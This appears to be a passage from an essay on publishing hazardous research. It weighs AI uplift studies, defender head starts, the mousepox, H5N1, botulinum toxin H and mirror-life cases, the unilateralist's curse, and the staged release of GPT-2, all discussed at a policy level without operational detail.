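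One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work. Another is that the AI gave poor advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had frequently been wrong. Newer models no longer made several of the most serious mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right, some of these novices did lack information. They had plenty available but no reliable way to tell which parts were correct and relevant.

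Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. The three work at SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological misuse, and draw on their colleagues' long experience in laboratories. The trial conflicts with their argument less than it seems to, because inexperience can stop most novices without stopping all of them, and five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI.

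Researchers also have less evidence about people in the Goldilocks zone than about beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, including one with 30 experts that found no significant benefit and two laboratory studies with only eight and ten participants. These trials are too small to show much about who benefits most.

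The barrier has fallen faster in software. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people of varying skill attempted a set of simulated attacks, half of them with AI chatbots. The differences were mostly too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background.

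A few months later, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to an AI agent instead. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that models publicly available in April 2026 solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. In these tests, the user needed almost no absorption capacity because the agent supplied it. But nobody was defending the simulated targets, so the result does not show that a novice could get into a well-guarded system.

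AI agents can help experienced people more than beginners. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a security competition in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still a reason to doubt that AI makes everyone equally capable.

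These results make it risky to publish something on the grounds that few people could use it today. A publication is hard to take back, and the number of people able to use it can rise quickly. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider how hazardous information is likely to become, not only how hazardous it is now. This may not matter much for a software flaw that a patch will close within weeks. But the readers of a biological result that stays relevant for decades will include people with much better AI than anyone has today.

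AI can also make publication matter less by helping attackers discover things themselves. In the formula, it raises both a and d. If it raised them equally for everyone, experts and beginners would soon be able to find and use the same knowledge, and a paper would change little. The tests of how well AI finds software flaws suggest this has not happened yet. Being told where to look still saves an attacker a lot of work, and AI has increased the number of people who can use the hint.

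## What defenders can do with earlier knowledge

Publishing makes people safer only if defenders can do something useful with what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have learned it anyway, how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it would cost to spread that solution.

A publication can give defenders an insight to build on, or it can only warn them of a possible misuse. A warning helps little if there is one obvious way to misuse something, because defenders have already thought of it. It helps more if a system has many hidden weaknesses, although fixing one may not stop an expert. Some defenders would also find the insight without help. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employed many AI researchers, so it was probably better placed than most attackers to discover how someone might misuse AI on its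 platform.

Even new knowledge of an attack may not help with defence. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities but hardly more able to protect their own. A few basic facts, such as the size of the explosions, would have helped with civil defence, but knowing them isn't enough to make a bomb.

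### A patch, a lock and a voice

Software is the favourable case. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. If the flaw is in a website, the owner can fix it for every visitor at once. The backlog of AI-found flaws in 2026 shows that patches don't always come quickly, but most of those flaws can be fixed, and the main shortage is of people's time.

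Master-keyed locks are harder to fix. Blaze wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective "short of replacing a master keyed system with a non-mastered one". An owner who replaces the system pays for new locks and gives up the convenience of a master key. No manufacturer can send out the change overnight, so each owner has to decide to make it for each building.

Deception that relies on ordinary trust may be harder still to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that few people would want to lose. A company can tell its staff to ring back before sending money, but thousands of companies and families would each have to adopt such a rule and keep to it when a caller sounds upset or impatient.

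Automatic detection helps less than it might seem to. A system that spots artificial voices may have to listen to everyone's calls, and it will sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The paper on Grover, a fake-news generator, found that after a detector filtered the generated articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Another suggestion was to warn the public that convincing fakes exist, but people who heed the warning may also stop believing true reports.

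Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from comparisons like these that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws is. They count only the effects on security, so a paper they would judge harmful might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic value.

### What a head start is worth

A head start is the time defenders have to act before attackers can use the knowledge. Suppose defenders replace vulnerable systems at a steady pace and need S years to replace them all. Without a warning, they begin when the attacks begin. With a warning, they begin H years earlier. As long as H is less than S, the warning reduces the total time that systems are open to attack to this fraction of what it would have been:

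(1 − H/S)²

The fraction is squared because fewer systems are still open when the attacks start, and defenders finish replacing those sooner.

This example uses a three-year head start and invented repair times. If a patch reaches everyone within three months, defenders fix every system before the first attack. If owners take twenty years to replace their locks, the head start reduces exposure by only 28 per cent. If replacement takes a century, the reduction is about 6 per cent. If nothing can be fixed, S is infinite and a head start of any length achieves nothing.

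H also depends on the publisher. If attackers can use a paper on the day it appears, publishing it gives defenders no head start. The best time for a public warning is when defenders can already act on it but attackers can't yet use it. This is hard to arrange in biology, because vaccines and drugs can take many years to develop, and every attempt at a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, has failed.

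### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers published the surprising finding that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Before vaccination eradicated it, the related smallpox virus killed more people in the twentieth century than all of that century's wars. The obvious fear was that someone might release a smallpox virus that the vaccine could not stop.

Lewis and colleagues record several arguments for and against publication. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise do something similar with a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Some experts later said the paper had helped by showing that vaccination alone might not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs. Critics replied that information about how to manipulate such a virus could only endanger people.

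The government's reason mainly concerns well-meaning scientists who might cause an accident, rather than wrongdoers. To prevent the accident, a scientist only has to read the warning and not do the experiment. There were stories at the time of researchers who got alarming results, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, those researchers left the next group without a warning.

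Drugs are a slower and less certain defense. The case for them depends on chemists finding a drug, governments paying for it and stockpiling it, and all this happening before anyone misuses the paper.

It is unclear whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway. If the result was as predictable as the researchers' colleagues said, both a trained attacker and the people responsible for defence could have predicted it, which weakens the case against publishing as well as the case for it. But the researchers themselves were surprised, which suggests that at least some defenders did learn something sooner. Drug research followed, so they could act on it, although fear of bioterrorism after the attacks of autumn 2001 would probably have led to some of that research anyway. Nobody can say whether anyone with bad intentions took an interest in the paper. Lewis and colleagues think that "raising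 the alarm" may not be a good enough reason to publish when the worst case threatens civilisation and a finding supplies a large part of what an attacker lacks.

### H5N1 influenza

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that the H5N1 bird flu virus had become contagious among mammals in his laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment. H5N1 does not spread reliably between people, but it often kills those who catch it from birds. From 2003 to early 2018, 454 of the 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases were fatal, or about 53 per cent. The true fatality rate may be lower, because mild cases are less likely to reach a laboratory. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a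 fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, objected to publishing the two papers in full. Opponents of publication feared the genetic details would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous strain. Many also thought the scientists should not have done the work at all, because it created a risk instead of dealing with one.

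Supporters answered that health officials needed the details for surveillance. The relevant genetic changes already existed in wild bird flu viruses, though not all in the same strain, so the virus might naturally evolve to spread between people. Officials who knew which changes mattered could look for them in samples from birds.

Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors. The argument that an attacker would find the result anyway is unusually strong for nature, because viruses evolve whether or not anyone publishes. Against this threat, withholding the result would have hindered only the people watching for a natural outbreak. The argument is much weaker for human attackers. Two groups did reach the result independently, but both were run by leading virologists with well-equipped laboratories, so their success is little evidence of what a terrorist could do.

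The value for surveillance was also only potential, because a list of warning signs is useful only if somebody samples enough birds, tests the samples quickly and has a plan for a bad result. Most of the people who do that work are specialists, so it is debatable whether the whole world needed the list.

Fouchier had already announced the result in Malta when the board objected, so the board could protect only the details. It withdrew its objection after the researchers revised their manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers observed a moratorium on this type of work that was later mostly lifted. New American policies required officials to vet such proposals before funding them.

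Defenders probably learned something earlier than they otherwise would have, and they had at least some means of using it. It remains unknown whether human attackers would have found it anyway, or whether any would use it. A pandemic that surveillance prevented would leave no clear trace, and neither would a reader who has kept the papers for later. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument over publication largely unresolved.

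### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They said it differed substantially from the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked to publish their papers without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The journal agreed, explaining that nobody had yet developed an antitoxin.

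Given the reasoning about head starts, withholding the sequence looks sensible. If there is no remedy, the data might help an attacker and would give defenders nothing to hand out. But scientists need data to look for a remedy, and by keeping it back, the researchers and the journal sharply limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin or check whether a new one was needed.

When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium that makes the toxin, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. They published these findings in 2016. For about two years, the people responsible for defence had wrongly believed they had no treatment for it.

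People can reasonably disagree about how much of that delay the missing sequence caused. With the sequence, other scientists could have compared the toxin with known types immediately, but they would still have needed the toxin itself to test the antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues conclude only that the restriction probably slowed work on a treatment and that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. They also quote a commentary on the reassessment that called it unethical to hold back competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. That concern applies beyond this case, because anyone who withholds data for safety reasons also keeps it from rivals.

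Attackers would probably not have got the sequence anyway, at least not easily, so the usual argument for publishing did not apply. Wider disclosure would still probably have done more good than harm, because defenders already had the remedy and lacked only the knowledge that it worked. The worst case was also limited. Lewis and colleagues describe it as a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and one that would take considerable sophistication to make.

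Hindsight makes the decision look worse than it was. If the first papers had been right, the same secrecy might now look prudent, and nobody could be sure in 2013 whether they were right. But the researchers and the journal seem to have underrated the risk of relying on a claim that only outsiders could properly check.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can have left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of each of the main ones. Mirror life is hypothetical life built from the opposite versions. Because immune systems and natural predators often recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium.

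In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread irreversibly through the environment. The 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such bacteria, recommended that nobody do so without compelling evidence that it was safe. They thought the ability to make them was probably at least a decade away. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

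*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists had already written in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and that anyone planning to make them should think carefully first. Few people took much notice. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". The foundation then made two awards for work towards mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

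This was the reverse of an attention hazard, because the people who had overlooked a published idea were defenders, and publicity helped them.

The scientists checked the danger of mirror cells in private before they announced it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described it to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked leading immunologists and ecologists, who could not reassure him either. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of experts tried to refute the idea that mirror cells would be an existential threat. In the second half of 2024 the group wrote up its findings. Its members also briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments, the United Nations and others, to avoid blindsiding anybody, Glass told Ornes.

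The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which accompanied the warning, acknowledges that it draws attention to something destructive and that this is not always the best way to deal with a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. First, well-intentioned scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Second, a reckless or malicious group could not do so soon by itself, because success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. The warning would stop respectable scientists and funders from unknowingly providing these, and in the near term it would tell a wrongdoer very little of practical use.

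The warning appeared when the Goldilocks zone was empty, meaning no attacker could absorb the knowledge and use it, but funders could act on it the next day. A later warning would have helped attackers more and everyone else less. Private briefings could not have replaced it, because the people who had to hold back worked at laboratories and funding bodies in many countries, and nobody had a list of them.

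Adamala and colleagues considered countermeasures against mirror life and judged them very unlikely to be sufficient, mainly because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. Glass says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the authors could think of one that would save the biosphere. With no known cure to prepare, even a head start of thirty years would help defenders little. But as long as the organism doesn't exist, people can still prevent the harm by not making it.

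That remedy also means giving up fairly little, because researchers can make mirror molecules, some of which may become medicines, without making a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that individual mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite.

### What followed, and what critics said

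By 2026 the warning had changed what scientists and funders said they would do. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Later that year, two writers in Think Global Health said they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making it. Several American funders have said they won't pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

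Nobody has enforced a ban on creating mirror life. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even a narrow ban on research aimed directly at that goal. There is more disagreement about work on complex cell components, which could serve medicine but would also bring a mirror cell closer. According to United Nations University's summary of a United Nations brief, mirror life is still at least a decade away, but the ability to develop it is growing and lower costs could increase the number of groups able to try.

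The remedy therefore has to keep working as the technology improves, and against people who never agreed to it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because it may be impossible to contain afterwards. They reject secrecy because it is infeasible when the materials and skills are available around the world, and because it would probably make rival countries suspicious. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the original warning, is less confident than his co-authors that outsiders lack the means. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. That doesn't mean they could finish, but it suggests that the barriers have already fallen somewhat.

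One objection is that the danger is too remote to justify an alarm. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that might benefit medicine. Andrew Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, also doubted that it was wise to sound an alarm so far ahead. But if they are right about the timing, that partly supports the warning, because a warning helps attackers least when the capability is furthest away. Their objection is stronger against restrictions on work with useful molecules, and Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most of that work.

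The other objection is that mirror bacteria would not be very dangerous. Ellington thinks they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and die out. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, because some short mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and should still work. Ireland cites early computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but Perrin could still be right, since a few could be enough to treat a patient. Antibiotics would not protect wild animals and plants. But if Perrin is right about immunity, the main reason for alarm largely disappears.

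Scientists can test part of the argument without building anything close to a mirror organism, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such experiments. Because the argument has been published, sceptics everywhere can look for mistakes in it, which secrecy prevented with botulinum toxin H. Work on detection has also begun. Participants in the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) asked which tools could detect mirror cells, and in November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible method. A detector might help enforce a ban or catch an early leak, but it would not stop an organism that had already spread.

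The scientists who issued the warning did rely on the claim that it would happen anyway, but they had in mind curious colleagues rather than criminals. Attackers had been able to read about the general idea since 1992 but could do nothing with it. It is uncertain whether any would want to use a weapon that might kill everyone, including themselves, and the main worry in Think Global Health is extremists who want to cause as much harm as possible. After overlooking the danger for a quarter of a century, defenders clearly learned of it sooner than they would have without the warning. They have also acted on it, though restraint has been easy so far because nobody was close to succeeding. Restraint will be harder to maintain if a mirror cell becomes cheap to make. No experiment can fully settle how dangerous such a cell would be without creating one, and if the publicity has given somebody the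 idea, it could be decades before anyone finds out.

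## When "someone else would publish it" is a bad reason

Researchers often defend a risky publication by citing what their colleagues will do, rather than what criminals will do. They say another group will soon release the same result, so holding it back achieves nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual publication" for the possibility that someone else would publish the same knowledge if you did not.

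The claim that someone else would publish the knowledge is different from the claim that attackers would find it themselves, although attackers end up with it either way. Attackers can make their own discovery without anyone's cooperation, but publication by someone else depends on the choices of other researchers, who worry about the same risks and may be relying on the same excuse. Publication can also give the knowledge to attackers who could never have discovered it. The long record of simultaneous discovery in science suggests that a rival could publish, but it is very weak evidence of what a criminal could find.

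### A rule for the field

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore whether someone else would publish the same thing. They should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The answer may well be to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the related excuse that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. When OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, some critics objected that its output was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Later models, including the fake-news generator Grover, soon began to remove that limitation. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to develop from it.

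The opposing view is that people should judge a choice by the difference it makes. A group that withholds a result which appears elsewhere a month later has protected hardly anyone and has lost the credit for the discovery. Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise. He thought most people would be reluctant to take this excuse seriously, but that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the same difficulty. If an act is wrong only when it makes things worse, an act that changes nothing can't be wrong, even when enough such acts together do great harm.

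According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, he objected to the reply "what if everyone did it?" because it is unclear how to describe what everyone would be doing. Shevlane and Dafoe's question has the same problem, since the answer depends on how the rule is described. "Publish AI research" is probably a good rule for the field, and "publish tools for writing fake news" may be a bad one. "Publish whenever another group is about to" would again allow a group to publish because someone else would, which is the argument the question was meant to exclude.

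Glover had a better answer for small contributions. He imagined a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each of whom has a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every plate, no single theft makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but all the villagers lose their lunch. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm equal to one lunch. His argument applies to a series of papers that each bring a harmful tool slightly closer, but not to several groups with the same result, because the first publication reveals the whole result and the others add almost nothing.

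### Ten groups with the same result

Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result, and each publishes because the other nine would. Each group is right that the result would have come out without it. Yet the ten together caused the release, because the result would have stayed unpublished if they had all kept quiet.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shot changes whether the victim dies. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm alone. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example of the ten publishers, that group is all ten.

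The shooting is a case of overdetermined harm because each of two causes was sufficient. Research is usually more like the chemical weapons job, where one person acts and a replacement is waiting. One group publishes, and the others lose interest because they can no longer be first. Katz, writing about consumers, argues that a purchase can contribute to a massively overdetermined harm without making a difference to it, though the contribution may be tiny. A group that publishes first and alone can't claim that its contribution is tiny, because its paper is the one attackers read.

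Even people who care only about the difference they make should be suspicious of the ten groups' reasoning, because it is circular. Each group would publish only because it expects the others to. If each expected the others to stay silent, it would see that publishing would make all the difference, and it would keep quiet too. Both outcomes are stable, and a group that thinks only about its own effect has no way to choose between them, though asking Shevlane and Dafoe's question would settle it. In practice, the first step on either view is to find out what the other groups intend to do.

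Some of those groups may intend to publish whatever anyone says, because they think the risk is small or don't care about it. They still have to be considered, since a rule for the field doesn't bind people who reject it. A sensible compromise is to count only the publications that would still happen if everyone open to persuasion held back. That would include a rival's paper that is already at the printer, but not one that a rival is hesitating to publish for the same reasons as you.

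### When publication only comes sooner

The rival's paper is often still months away. In that case, publishing now gives attackers extra time, and the publisher is responsible for it.

Suppose defenders are already working on a problem and will be ready in nine months. If someone else publishes in six months, attackers have three months to use the knowledge. If you publish today, they have nine. You can justify three of those months by saying that someone else would have published it, but not the other six.

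If defenders won't start work until a paper is published, and then need nine months, attackers get nine months whether it is published now or later. Waiting only postpones the danger, along with whatever good the paper would do. A delay of months is therefore much more valuable if somebody is using the time to prepare.

The value of one group's restraint also depends on how many others hold back. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of ten groups is equally likely to publish at any time and would take five years on average if it were the only one.

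| Groups that withhold | Average wait until someone publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 1 | 6.7 months |
| 5 | 1 year |
| 8 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 5 years |

The first group to hold back gives the world about 20 more days, while the ninth adds two and a half years. A researcher who looks at the top of the table can honestly conclude that restraint is hardly worth the trouble, but if everyone reasons this way, too few groups will hold back to gain the longer delays at the bottom.

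### The most optimistic group decides

So far the groups have agreed that the result is dangerous. If they disagree, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would be good. Even if nobody is selfish or reckless, some will overestimate the benefits by chance, and one of them acting is enough to affect everyone.

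In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. Each person acts if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose publishing a result has a true value of −1, and each group's error in estimating that value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake. With five groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

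The curse also makes the excuse more believable. A cautious member of the ten can correctly calculate a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish. If the cautious groups publish for that reason, their better judgement makes no difference.

The model assumes that people make errors independently, but researchers in the same field read the same papers and may share blind spots. If they all made exactly the same error, ten groups would be no more likely than one to release something harmful. In real cases, errors are probably partly shared. However, the rewards for publishing first, which the model leaves out, would make the problem worse.

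Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may itself leak dangerous knowledge. They can let a vote or an existing institution decide. If neither is available, they can work out a new procedure together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they decided by consensus to pause recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines.

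Someone who can't consult the others can still require a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above about 1, rather than above zero. In the example, that cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50 per cent to 9. A good release with a true value of +1 would still happen 94 per cent of the time, instead of almost always.

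One objection is that many good things began with one person defying everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the public might have a claim to vote as well as the insiders. They also concede that more conformity would do harm where people are already too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more strongly, and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else. The model applies equally to vetoes. If any one party can block a publication, the most pessimistic party decides, and too little is published.

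### GPT-2 and its copies

AI researchers had a version of this argument in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that language-processing researchers mostly thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised the delay in releasing GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when his own team released a model in full, he argued that the dangers were a reason for openness.

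OpenAI said in its GPT-2 announcement, which *The Hacker Learns to Trust* quotes, that some researchers could reproduce the work. It said that holding back the model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

Connor Leahy, a student, was one of the first to try to replicate GPT-2. He trained a model of the same size with free computing from Google and announced that he would release it on 1 July. He asked for counterarguments and read every reply. An hour with OpenAI's staff did not persuade him, but he changed his mind about releasing the model after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting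 one another's safety concerns before then.

His copy was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already released, so withholding it protected nobody directly. In an *Addendum* he suggested that the model might still have helped someone build a better one, and that releasing it would have undermined his message. The decision itself made almost no difference. It was worth more if it encouraged other groups to wait, though nobody has measured whether it did.

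Several other groups could have published a full-size GPT-2 but waited, so "someone else would publish it" was false for six months. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had publicly released a full-size model.

It became true later that month, when the two Brown University students published their copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues justified the release partly by saying that their efforts were "not unique". They were right that others had done the same work, but the others had kept their models private. Of at least half a dozen possible releases, one was enough to make such a model public, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

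### The case for releasing Grover

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made a more careful case for openness. It found that the best existing detectors could tell articles generated by Grover from human ones with 73 per cent accuracy, while Grover, adapted as a detector, managed 92 per cent. Defenders therefore need access to the generator if the best detector is built from it.

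Rowan Zellers also argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that Grover was not yet good enough to do significant damage, and that a serious adversary would train a larger model anyway, since Grover's largest version had cost only $35,000. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule doesn't exclude the second argument, because it is about attackers' own abilities, but the argument covers only adversaries with money and skill.

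The team acted as if restricting access could help. It published the code and the smaller models, but at first gave the largest one only to research teams that applied, more than thirty of them. Zellers admitted that the team had made these rules "in a completely unilateral way" and that the next group might choose different ones. He suggested letting reviewers vote on whether to release a model, which resembles one of Bostrom and colleagues' remedies.

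The next group, Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown, built their copy of GPT-2 by modifying Grover's code and kept most of its settings. Grover's release had made GPT-2 easier to copy, and people then used the copy to argue that withholding GPT-2 was pointless. Glover had warned about such spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference leads to other acts that do.

### What a replication proves

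Gokaslan and colleagues emphasised that the two students had no previous experience with language models, and put the cost of training at about $50,000. They concluded that an overwhelming number of interested parties could do the same. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI failures, concludes more narrowly that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have copied the model.

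The narrower conclusion is better. The students had Grover's code, and Google provided the computing, as it had for Leahy. A lone spammer probably could not have paid for that much computing. Leahy's failure also suggests that copying the model was harder than the students' success made it look. A replication shows only that someone could build the model, so it isn't evidence that any attacker wanted to.

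The students could have proved the same point about attackers without releasing the weights to everyone. They could have published their costs and test results and let others examine the model privately.

Once the copy was public, further delay protected very little. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had kept to its schedule in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.

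### What became of the feared harm

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not found them doing it. Its partners did show that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility.

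The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked. There may have been no misuse because GPT-2 was too weak, because few people wanted it, or because OpenAI had held it back. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and good fake text is hard to spot.

That time produced more knowledge than protection. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of text generated by the full model, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector misjudged 5 per cent of both human and machine articles, people would have written about five out of six of the articles it flagged. OpenAI published the detector anyway, knowing that it could also help adversaries avoid detection.

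In 2024, Clark compared the decision to a financial bet, in which someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, Willison notes, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20, and much larger models were openly available. Harm from those later models is poor evidence about the choice in 2019, which could only have delayed public access to a weaker model.

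## Telling those who can fix it first

If other people are likely to find a flaw soon, whoever has already found it has a reason to report it quickly, though not necessarily to everyone at once. The people who can fix the flaw need to know before attackers do, and a private report tells them without helping attackers find it.

A private report achieves more when attackers are more likely to rediscover the flaw. In the earlier worked example, it cuts the time a skilled attacker can expect to use the flaw from about two years to 11 days. For an unskilled attacker, who probably wouldn't have found it, a report cuts that time from 16 days to a few hours.

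In the extreme case, the attacker already knows about the flaw and can exploit it until the fix arrives, whether the report is private or public. Even then, publishing is better only if it speeds up the fix or lets owners protect themselves in the meantime.

### From report to release

Coordinated disclosure usually starts with a report, followed by confirmation, a fix, an embargo and a public release. In 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, followed all these steps for a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server.

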